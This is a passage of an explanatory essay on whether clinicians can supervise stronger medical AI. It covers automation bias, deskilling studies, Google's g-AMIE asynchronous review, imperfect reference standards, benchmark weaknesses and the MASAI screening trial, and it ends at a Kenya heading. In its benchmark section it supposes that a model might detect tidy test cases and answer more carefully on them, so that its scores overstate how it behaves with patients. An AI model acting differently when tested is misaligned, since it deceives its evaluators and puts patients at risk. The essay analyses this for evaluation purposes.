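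The studies of clinicians are less unfavorable to human-AI teams than the broader meta-analysis. Liu and others, in a different paper from PhysicianBench, pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that they found AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* puts the improvement at seven percentage points over clinicians alone and reports that fewer than half of the teams beat both. The JAMA essay uses the same research to argue that teams did not outperform AI alone. That would not establish the essay's claim that physicians make the result worse, because the teams could have done as well as AI alone.

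There is even less evidence about language models. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In a pooled analysis of two of them, clinicians with a model scored about five points higher than clinicians alone on combined measures of diagnosis and management. But the predicted range for a new setting runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, which is too wide to guide a hospital. Another randomized study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found no significant difference between physicians with AI and AI alone, but its uncertainty was also wide enough to include a large benefit or a large loss.

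The premise that AI is better on its own is open to dispute. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* cites a meta-analysis by Takita and others of 83 studies, which found that AI models had an average diagnostic accuracy of 52.1 percent and that expert physicians scored 15.8 percentage points higher. Emanuel and his co-authors set aside what appears to be the same analysis because 80 of its studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, given how much models have improved, but they rely on the trial with GPT-4 and the 2024 meta-analysis, and the experiments behind both are old too.

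### When the advice is wrong

Other experiments deliberately give clinicians bad advice to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

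The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Even experts accepted many wrong suggestions, making errors they would probably have avoided by reading the scans alone.

The radiologists also chose a different rating nearly a fifth of the time when they were shown the correct one. That corresponds to an *f* of about 0.2, four times the value in the table. Entering these figures in the formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If a system were right 70 percent of the time, as in the last 40 mammograms, review by the least experienced group would lower its accuracy to about 62 percent, while review by the most experienced group would raise it to about 71 percent. If the most experienced group behaved the same way with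 a system that was right 92 percent of the time, they would lower its accuracy to about 79 percent.

This supports the JAMA argument more directly than the GPT-4 trial does, because the radiologists had a specific recommendation to accept or reject. But neighboring categories of suspicion are easy to confuse, so some of the overrides that looked like mistakes may have been harmless differences of opinion. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, and radiologists might have deferred more to a better system. If so, they would have overridden fewer correct ratings and probably missed even more of the wrong ones.

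The pattern extends beyond mammograms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice helped greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This is a problem for supervising stronger systems, whose answers will often be harder to check. Explanations of the AI's reasoning don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

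Review still stops many errors. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of computer programs that read heart tracings and wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that doctors often treat with blood thinners. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and rejected it in the rest, and 10 percent of all the misdiagnosed cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians could check the tracing themselves, which is much easier than deciding whether a patient with a recent ulcer should restart her medicine.

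### What a clinician may know that the system doesn't

In most of these experiments, the physician and the AI had the same written case. Critics of the essay think this makes the results a poor guide to practice. A reader's comment under Prasad's post argues that a human expert has already assembled and checked the facts in a test case, leaving the physician nothing to correct. Real records are messier, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening. A physician in a clinic can ask which entry is true.

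The objection is sound, and the formula shows how much it could matter. Suppose the woman with the ulcer has been taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, which raises her risk of bleeding, and her record doesn't mention it. If she tells her physician, he has a good reason to override the system, and patients like her would raise both *d* and *c*. But he has this advantage only because he talked to her. A physician who reviews recommendations using only the record lacks the same information as the system, so the objection does little to defend that kind of review.

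Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that AI can ask patients the questions itself. Wachter cited an Oxford study in which laypeople using AI did much worse at diagnosis than AI working from a prepared case, since people often don't know which facts matter. In their reply, which Wachter published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), they object that the participants were passing on someone else's symptoms. One participant changed "the worst headache" to "a bad headache", which a patient in that much pain would be unlikely to do. They are right that this makes the study a poor test of patients talking directly to AI. Still, a woman who doesn't think of ibuprofen as a medicine could fail to mention it when describing her own symptoms.

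Better evidence comes from Zeltzer's study of 461 real patient visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient. The physicians still made worse recommendations than the AI had, which weakens the claim that AI outperforms physicians only on cases that experts have prepared. But some physicians may not have read the AI's recommendations, so the result may partly reflect physicians working without its help. The comparison also covers only the recommendations, not what later happened to the patients.

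Patients' wishes can change which answer is right. The physician Rajiva Gupta argues in the Hindustan Times that automating diagnosis can't settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or even wanted. Suppose the best way to prevent a stroke is to restart the blood thinner today, but the woman is terrified of another bleed and, knowing the risk, would rather wait. A test would count the physician's delay as a mistake, even though he was respecting her decision.

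Scoring errors of this kind could reverse the result. At 92 percent accuracy, the physician in the table corrected 32 errors and seemed to replace 46 correct answers with wrong ones. If more than 7 of those 46 overrides gave patients the treatment they had knowingly chosen, her review improved care. Each of those overrides would change the net result by two, because it would count as a correction of the system's error instead of a mistake by the physician. An AI system could also ask patients what they want, and a hurried doctor may not, so the example is more useful for deciding how to score overrides than for judging who listens better.

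The American Medical Association (AMA) defends the physician's role on broader grounds. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. In August 2026 it released a framework with the Digital Medicine Society that makes physicians responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and risk against each patient's goals. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, doubts in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He is presumably right about most people today, and a patient with chest pain also needs someone to examine her. But a patient's preference for a doctor does not show that the doctor is right to override the AI, and the AMA represents a profession whose work is at stake.

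Whyte's objections to the evidence are stronger. According to TecnoAndroid, he points out that many of the studies are simulations, many were not blinded, and some don't support the essay's conclusion. Emanuel answers that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that the forecast is about the next four years. This is a fair defense of a prediction, but it gives hospitals no reason to remove physicians from decisions now. Ranji adds that during decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, hospitals often did better on things that were easy to measure without making their patients healthier.

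Wachter accepts that doctors may sometimes get in the way when the facts of a case are already in order, but he mainly objects that doctors do much more than choose diagnoses and treatments. He compares them to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they also take in parcels and listen to complaints. Doctors likewise break bad news and help people make hard choices. Emanuel and Baker-Butler respond that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone, whereas physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

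Neither side's point settles whether the doctor should have the final say, because a hospital could keep someone to explain a diagnosis, comfort the patient and find out what she wants without letting that person overrule the system on decisions such as the choice of antibiotic. Prasad suggests that this person need not always be a specialist, and might be a nurse with a good bedside manner. A physician who is poor at talking with patients might still be an excellent reviewer if she could tell when the system was wrong.

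Some evidence also supports combining human and machine judgments without giving one doctor a veto. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems made the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. A less accurate judge can therefore still be useful, provided the group gives each opinion the right weight. That research, too, used written cases.

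Emanuel concedes that few of the studies took place in real clinical care. A convincing trial would assign similar patients at random to AI alone or to AI with a physician who could override it, and would record deaths, strokes and other serious harm as well as correct answers. Emanuel says the main obstacle is that nobody has worked out how to regulate or pay for such care, or who would be liable for it.

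## What would clinicians need in order to supervise a stronger system?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026). Whether that approval protects patients depends on the conditions in which clinicians work. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen name four in a commentary summarized by Duke Health's *Comment*: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. To supervise a system that reasons better than they do, clinicians also need information it lacks, and they have to keep up their skills in the work it now does for them.

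### Time

*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) makes the best-known case that clinicians can't do this job. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals leave much of the work of keeping AI safe to whichever clinician is in the room, and that most clinicians lack both the time and the expertise for it.

Clinicians would need more time. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day and spends five minutes checking the system's advice on each needs another hour and 40 minutes, and careful checking takes longer. To keep the system's answer from influencing hers, she could reach her own conclusion first, which *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the mark of well-judged reliance. But then she does all the work she would have done without the system, and must also resolve any disagreement.

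Often, a clinic has no doctor qualified to supervise the system. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price imagines a tool that does work that used to require an ophthalmologist. If an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer, a clinic without one gains nothing from the tool. Poorer hospitals also lack the staff to test a system before using it, so they leave more of the checking to their already rushed clinicians, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains. The places that would gain the most from a strong system are therefore likely to be the least able to supervise it.

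### Knowledge of how the system fails

Doctors can't work out from medical expertise alone how a particular program goes wrong. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist could be an expert on pneumonia and still have no reason to suspect this.

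Clinicians cannot detect some failures by looking at one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor might have noticed the false alarms but could not have used her own patients to work out what share of cases the program missed.

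General training in AI does not seem to be enough. In one trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of the cases for half of the physicians, who reasoned less accurately than the others. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert, which suggests that warning physicians specifically about machines would not solve the problem.

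Specific warnings would help a supervisor more than general ones, for example that a system tends to underestimate bleeding risk in patients who have recently had an ulcer. Someone must first find such a pattern, usually by comparing the system's advice with what happened to many patients. If a system is stronger than any clinician, even its developer may not know some of these patterns.

### Information and authority

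Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may undergo an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. If she rejects it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. And if the tool is right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable.

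A doctor has the authority to refuse a biopsy that the tool recommends, but refusing brings her more work and legal risk than agreeing does. Since most of the harm from an unnecessary biopsy falls on the patient, the doctor may order one even if she is fairly sure that the tool is wrong. Toro-Tobon objects that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A hospital could make refusal easier by offering a quick second opinion and not requiring doctors to defend every override.

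The endocrinologist also needs to know what information the tool had. Suppose a scan from two years ago shows the same cyst at the same size. The old scan gives her a good reason to disagree if the tool saw only today's image, but she loses that advantage if it had both scans and still flagged the cyst. Supervisors therefore need to see a system's inputs as well as its answer, and to be able to get missing information by questioning the patient or ordering a test.

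### Skill that survives disuse

A supervisor who rarely does the work may get worse at it. Researchers call this deskilling, and the most direct evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the software and the three months after. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 percent of 648 after. The lower rate was still associated with the introduction of AI after adjustment for other factors, including patients' age and sex.

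A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study did not randomize doctors or patients. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and the season or another change at the centers could also have contributed. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the researchers concluded only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection.

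A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

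| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software. Their rate after its removal looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure. None of the changes for the experienced doctors was statistically significant.

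This is reassuring, though less so than it first appears. The range of uncertainty for the experienced group includes a fall from 28 percent to roughly 23, close to the Polish drop. Those doctors also got no measurable benefit from the software, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven did no more than 25 procedures in the last phase.

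The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore fade once the software is gone. Even if they are right, deskilling would remain a problem for supervisors, who need their own skill while they are still working with the system.

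A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI held steady over three years, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, described this as a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

All three studies concern spotting growths on a screen, so they don't show whether the physician in the blood thinner case would become worse at weighing a stroke against a bleed after five years of approving a system's recommendations. Trainees may be at greater risk because they could miss the repetition and correction through which doctors acquire such judgment, a concern that *Ontological deskilling* finds in earlier writing on the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes testing clinicians regularly without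 AI. Those tests would at least reveal a decline, though hospitals would have to give up some of the time the system saves.

### Google's attempt to design supervision

Google has tested a version of AMIE, its conversational system, intended to save the supervising physician's time while keeping her in control. With this version, called guardrailed AMIE or g-AMIE, the physician reviews the case after the conversation instead of following it live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight. An earlier service, Mo, required a doctor to rate every AI reply within 15 minutes, which limited how many patients it could handle.

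g-AMIE works in five steps:

1. It asks the patient about symptoms, medical history and medicines, in a text chat.
2. It forms a provisional list of diagnoses, which it doesn't share, and asks questions to distinguish between them. A separate AI agent screens each reply and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice.
3. It summarizes what the patient has said, asks for corrections, and explains that a physician will review the conversation.
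4. It writes a note with the patient's account, any measurements, its assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever she wants, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The study used actors and 60 invented cases. For comparison, 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants did the same job under the same rules. More experienced physicians then reviewed everyone's notes without knowing who or what had written them, and independent physicians judged the results.

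| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Put the right diagnosis first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Rated well overall after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

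The fourth row matters most for supervision. Of g-AMIE's 60 cases, the physicians' edits improved the diagnostic assessment in about 4 and made it worse in about 13. This fits the worry that reviewers spoil more answers than they repair when the system is stronger. The independent judges also thought reviewers had failed to properly edit g-AMIE's message to the patient in 43.3 percent of cases.

The result is weaker evidence against human review than it looks. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in quality between the edited and unedited notes, and the reviewers had no training in the task. Some edits added urgent referrals or other precautions, whose value is hard to score. Reviewers also lacked two things a supervisor needs. They didn't know which notes came from an AI system, so they couldn't use any knowledge of how such systems fail. They also couldn't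 question the patient themselves while reviewing, which several said they wanted to do.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But few doctors normally consult by typing, so the saving in an ordinary clinic could be different. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors. They acknowledge that the clinicians were doing an unfamiliar job designed around the strengths of AI, so the table doesn't show that g-AMIE would outperform the clinicians in their usual work.

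### When checking is easier than answering

One of g-AMIE's mistakes was to overlook a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, which led it to rate an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could catch this without being a better diagnostician than g-AMIE, because the patient's mention of the pain was in the transcript on the screen.

A physician can check many of a system's medical claims without relying on its reasoning, and this takes much less skill than producing the whole treatment plan. She may not have thought of a particular drug, but she can look up whether it interacts with the patient's other medicines. Ten medicines make 45 possible pairs, and an ordinary database can check them all. She can also recalculate a dose or a stroke risk score from the patient's weight, age and illnesses. If the system reports that a kidney test was normal in March, she can open the result.

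Such checks work less well for omissions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent when they worked alone to 39 percent with the AI. They could inspect the whole image, but no prompt directed them to the cancer.

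A novel diagnosis can be harder to check than to understand. Suppose a system concludes, from patterns in millions of records, that a patient's fatigue and joint pain come from a disorder no textbook describes. Unless a laboratory test can confirm the diagnosis, the physician has to judge the system's inference. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that this takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently. The review offers this as a hypothesis for why AI has helped doctors more with finding polyps and tumors than with open-ended diagnosis.

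Long-term prognosis is even harder to check. If a system gives a man a 30 percent chance of dying within ten years, the physician can't confirm the estimate now, and neither his death nor his survival would prove it wrong. Comparing many such predictions with outcomes would test the system's accuracy, but it would take ten years, and by then the hospital would probably be using another system.

Most real recommendations mix these kinds of claim. In the blood thinner case, the physician can confirm the date of the bleed, recalculate the stroke risk and look for interactions, but he can't check in the same way how the system weighed the danger of bleeding against the danger of stroke. A stronger system will probably make fewer mistakes in the parts he can check, so a larger share of its remaining errors will be in how it weighs the dangers.

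### Explanations and confidence scores

Developers often try to help supervisors by having the system explain its answers. Software that reads scans may color the areas that influenced its answer, and a language model can write out its reasons. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that many such explanations are approximations produced after the answer, not records of how the system reached it. A tiny change to the input can alter them, and two methods may give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. This may be one reason explanations can raise trust in a wrong answer. Price cites research in which clinicians often failed to recognize flawed or biased models even with tools meant to reveal the problem.

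Explanations also take time to read, and reviewers of g-AMIE's notes often deleted its justification of the diagnoses to shorten the notes. The transcript seems to have been more useful, because reviewers could check the note against it. In the researchers' qualitative assessment, reviewers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up. An explanation that points the doctor to evidence they can inspect is therefore more promising than one that only sounds reasonable.

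Confidence scores could save time if they identified the cases where the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 patients and marks 50 cases as doubtful. If those 50 include eight of the mistakes, a physician can find most of the mistakes by concentrating on the marked cases. If they include only one, concentrating on them draws her attention away from the other nine. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that systems display their uncertainty and have clear rules for passing a case to a person, but this design advice doesn't establish that doctors decide better when they see a score. Confidence is an unreliable guide in people too. In Google's study, the early-career physicians were more confident in their assessments and plans than the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but independent judges did not rate those parts of their notes more highly.

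### Price's two remedies

Price doesn't expect clinicians to leave the loop soon, so for now he would give them narrow, clearly defined duties. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking that the result is accurate. Hospitals should say which they want, train people for it, and monitor how well the person and the AI perform together. In the blood thinner case, a hospital might ask the physician to confirm the facts in the record, find out about medicines it omits, and learn which risk the woman fears more. The physician could do all this well without being better than the system at choosing treatments.

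In the long term, Price wants developers and regulators to stop assuming that a capable clinician will catch a system's errors. The Regulatory Review reports that he urges the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to test systems with minimal clinician oversight, under the conditions they might face where medical expertise is scarce. Once a system is in use, experts would check random samples of its work.

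This would make AI useful to the clinic without an ophthalmologist and would no longer depend on a tired doctor's attention. But spot checks often miss rare disasters. If a system makes a catastrophic error in one patient out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 cases has about an 82 percent chance of containing none. The experts would also have to recognize the error, and they might be no better than the woman's physician at judging a decision like the one about her blood thinner.

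## How can a system be tested when experts cannot reliably grade it?

Most tests of medical AI have the same weakness as Price's spot checks, because they depend on experts to recognize a mistake. Every test needs a reference standard, the answer or outcome used to judge a decision right or wrong, and that standard is often physicians' opinion. This does little harm when the system is weaker than the physicians, because the system is usually wrong when they disagree. When a stronger system disagrees, it may have made a mistake or avoided one the physicians made, but the test counts its decision as wrong in both cases.

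Suppose a system is right in 98 percent of yes-or-no decisions, a panel of physicians is right in 90 percent, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 decisions, both are right 882 times and both are wrong twice, so they agree 88.4 percent of the time. A hospital that required 95 percent agreement with the panel would reject the system. It would also reject a perfect system, which would agree with the panel 90 percent of the time. But it would accept a program that copied all the panel's decisions, although that program would be wrong five times as often as the first system.

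The score is also a poor measure of how good the system is. A system that agrees with this panel 88.4 percent of the time disagrees with it in 116 cases out of 1,000. If the panel was right in all 116, the system's true accuracy is 78.4 percent. If the 116 include all 100 of the panel's mistakes, the system's true accuracy is 98.4 percent.

Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, show how to correct for an imperfect standard. In the simplest case, where *A* is the agreement rate and *r* is the panel's accuracy, the system's accuracy is

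(*A* + *r* − 1) / (2*r* − 1).

With *A* at 0.884 and *r* at 0.9, this gives the system an accuracy of 98 percent. But the correction requires independent errors and a good estimate of the panel's accuracy. If the panel was right 95 percent of the time, the same agreement rate implies that the system is right only 92.7 percent of the time, less often than the panel.

Comparing a system with physicians on the same test is safer than setting a pass mark. If the physicians were 90 percent accurate and their errors were independent of the panel's, they would score 82 percent. The system's lead would shrink from 8 points to 6.4, but it would still score higher. In simulations, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in such differences only when one side's errors closely followed those of the reference standard and the other's did not.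 Physicians who learned from the same textbooks as the panel may share its errors, so a test that physicians grade could understate an AI system's lead. A model that learned from physicians' records could have the same advantage.

### Answer keys that experts wrote

Experts reading dental X-rays can miss most of the disease that is present. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* covers 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In 33 of them, the reference standard was a person's reading of the same image the AI had seen. But in an experiment on jaws from human cadavers, people reading a single digital X-ray found only 27 percent of the disease confirmed by examining the tissue. An AI that matched those readings perfectly would score 100 percent against them while missing nearly three-quarters of the disease.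 The gap may often be smaller, since ordinary dental X-rays detected 77 percent of the disease in an experiment on dogs.

A test's result can also depend on which experts grade the cases. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI. Scored against the labels in a public database, the students got 60.4 percent without the AI and 65.3 percent with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the images and judged 23 of them too uncertain to classify. On the other 27, the students got 78.4 percent without the AI and 80.8 percent with it, an improvement that was no longer statistically significant.

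The AI had learned from the same database's labels, so a student who accepted one of its mistakes could be marked correct. But the new panel is not clearly more reliable, because its members agreed poorly before they discussed the cases. With only 27 images left, a real benefit would also have been harder to detect.

According to *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025), experts often differ more from one another than AI models differ from the experts' consensus. The paper proposes comparing an AI's answer with the range of expert opinions rather than with a single expert's opinion. This is fairer to a system about as good as the experts, but it would still penalize a system for a better answer that none of them gave.

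*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that if two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, a coin flip will always match one of them. A tester therefore can't use cases where doctors disagree, such as the decision about the woman's blood thinner, to tell an expert from a novice. The tester could leave these cases out, but they may be where a superior system has the most to offer.

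Some researchers save effort by asking experts to review only the cases where the software and the radiologist disagree. *Retrospective batch analysis* tested the diagnostic accuracy of a clinically deployed algorithm that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It took a diagnosis as correct whenever the software and the radiologist's report agreed, and other doctors reviewed the remaining scans. In the example above, this method would cut the reviewers' work from 1,000 cases to 116 and leave only two shared errors undiscovered. But shared errors would be more common if the software had learned from radiologists' reports. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, warns that a model can appear accurate because it reproduces past clinical bias.

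### The limits of benchmarks

Benchmarks, the sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models, have these problems too, along with others. The first is saturation, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. Errors in the answer key then affect scores more than differences in skill do. If 3 percent of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97 percent, and a model can score 99 percent only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

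Harder benchmarks postpone saturation, but many still rely on expert opinion. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes how SCT-Bench scores its 750 questions by comparing a model's answers with the spread of answers from an expert panel. HealthBench uses 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for judging replies in 5,000 health conversations. Under such criteria, a reply can lose points for omitting a warning but can't gain any for a correct insight that the physicians never considered.

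Physicians don't have time to grade every answer in a large test, so developers often use language models as graders. MedHELM, which covers 121 medical tasks, uses a jury of models to apply criteria that experts defined. This makes large tests practical, but the jury may make the same errors as the model it is grading. If all the models learned the same outdated dosing advice, the jury could unanimously approve a dangerous answer.

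Test questions can also leak into a model's training data, in which case the model may recall the answers instead of working them out. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute over a Nature Medicine paper in which general models beat specialist medical tools on popular benchmarks. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the losing tools, objected that the benchmark questions had leaked. The company has an interest in that explanation, but outsiders can seldom check it without access to the training data. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre thought leakage unlikely in a different study, of emergency diagnosis, but said only a prospective study could rule it out. Such a study uses patients whose cases arise after the model is built, so their diagnoses can't be in its training data.

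A system may also detect that it is being tested. Test cases tend to be tidier than real records and often end with a clear question, and a model could learn to answer more carefully on cases with these features. Its score could then overstate how well it behaves with patients, even if it has no intention to deceive.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what clinicians do. Science News reports that very few evaluations of language models in medicine tested writing prescriptions, summarizing conversations or talking with patients. A high score on other tasks gives a hospital little reason to let a system do these.

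### Judging by what happens to patients

Evaluators can compare patient outcomes instead of relying on experts to grade a system's advice. If patients treated on the system's advice have fewer strokes and bleeds than similar patients treated on their physicians' advice, the system has done better, even if no physician understands why.

Researchers can sometimes test a system's diagnoses against later findings. They can give it a patient's record as it stood in March and compare its diagnosis with what surgeons found in June. This can show that the system would have recognized a disease before the doctors did, but not that an earlier diagnosis would have helped the patient. The confirmed cases are also a biased selection, because a patient whose doctors never suspected cancer probably never had a biopsy. A biopsy can also be wrong because the sample can miss the diseased tissue, as *Diagnostic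 Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes.

Treatment decisions are harder to judge this way, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. Comparing outcomes across many patients helps, but physicians may have followed the system mainly for healthier patients, which would make its recommendations look more effective than they are.

Hospitals can begin with shadow deployment, running a system on real patients' data without letting its output affect their care. This shows whether the system handles messy records, how often it disagrees with staff, and whether it gives alarming advice that someone should investigate before it reaches any patient. Real data also contain fewer of the artificial signs that a system is being tested. But if the system recommends restarting a blood thinner and the physician waits, the hospital observes only what happens after waiting, so it cannot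 tell whether restarting would have been better.

A randomized trial fills that gap. Researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a difference in outcomes too large to be luck is probably due to the system. In the blood thinner example, the physician and the system agree on 740 of 1,000 patients, who would receive the same treatment either way. A hospital could randomize only the other 260, following the system for half and the physician for the rest. It would learn whose advice served patients better when the two conflicted, but nothing about the 20 cases where both were wrong. Patients would have to consent, and the trial would be ethical only while there was real doubt about which advice was better.

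Few AI tools have gone through such a trial. Evidence of their value to patients is scarce, according to a Nature Medicine editorial quoted by Futurism. Two large trials, one in Sweden and one in Kenya, show what such evidence can establish and how much work it takes to produce.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in a national breast screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system sorted the mammograms by risk, sending low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

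Early results were promising. In the AI group, radiologists did 44 percent less reading and screening found 29 percent more cancers, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers does not prove that screening has improved, because some grow so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone.

The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. A lump that a woman finds a year after a clear mammogram is evidence of a possible miss, and no expert has to reread the image to discover it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported these results after the follow-up.

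| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers found at screening, out of all known cancers | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the range of uncertainty runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more, and it narrowly passed. This supports the claim that screening did not become much worse while radiologists did far less reading, but it doesn't establish the 12 percent reduction that ecancer reports in its opening sentence.

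The larger share of cancers found at screening should also be interpreted carefully. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, in which case earlier treatment could help, and others might never have caused trouble. Future rounds should help to distinguish these possibilities, because if the extra cancers were found early, there should be fewer to find later.

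MASAI is still strong evidence, because its main result does not depend on radiologists being better than the AI at reading mammograms. But it tested one AI system, with one type of mammography machine, in one country. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial can't show how the AI would perform alone.

### Primary care in Kenya

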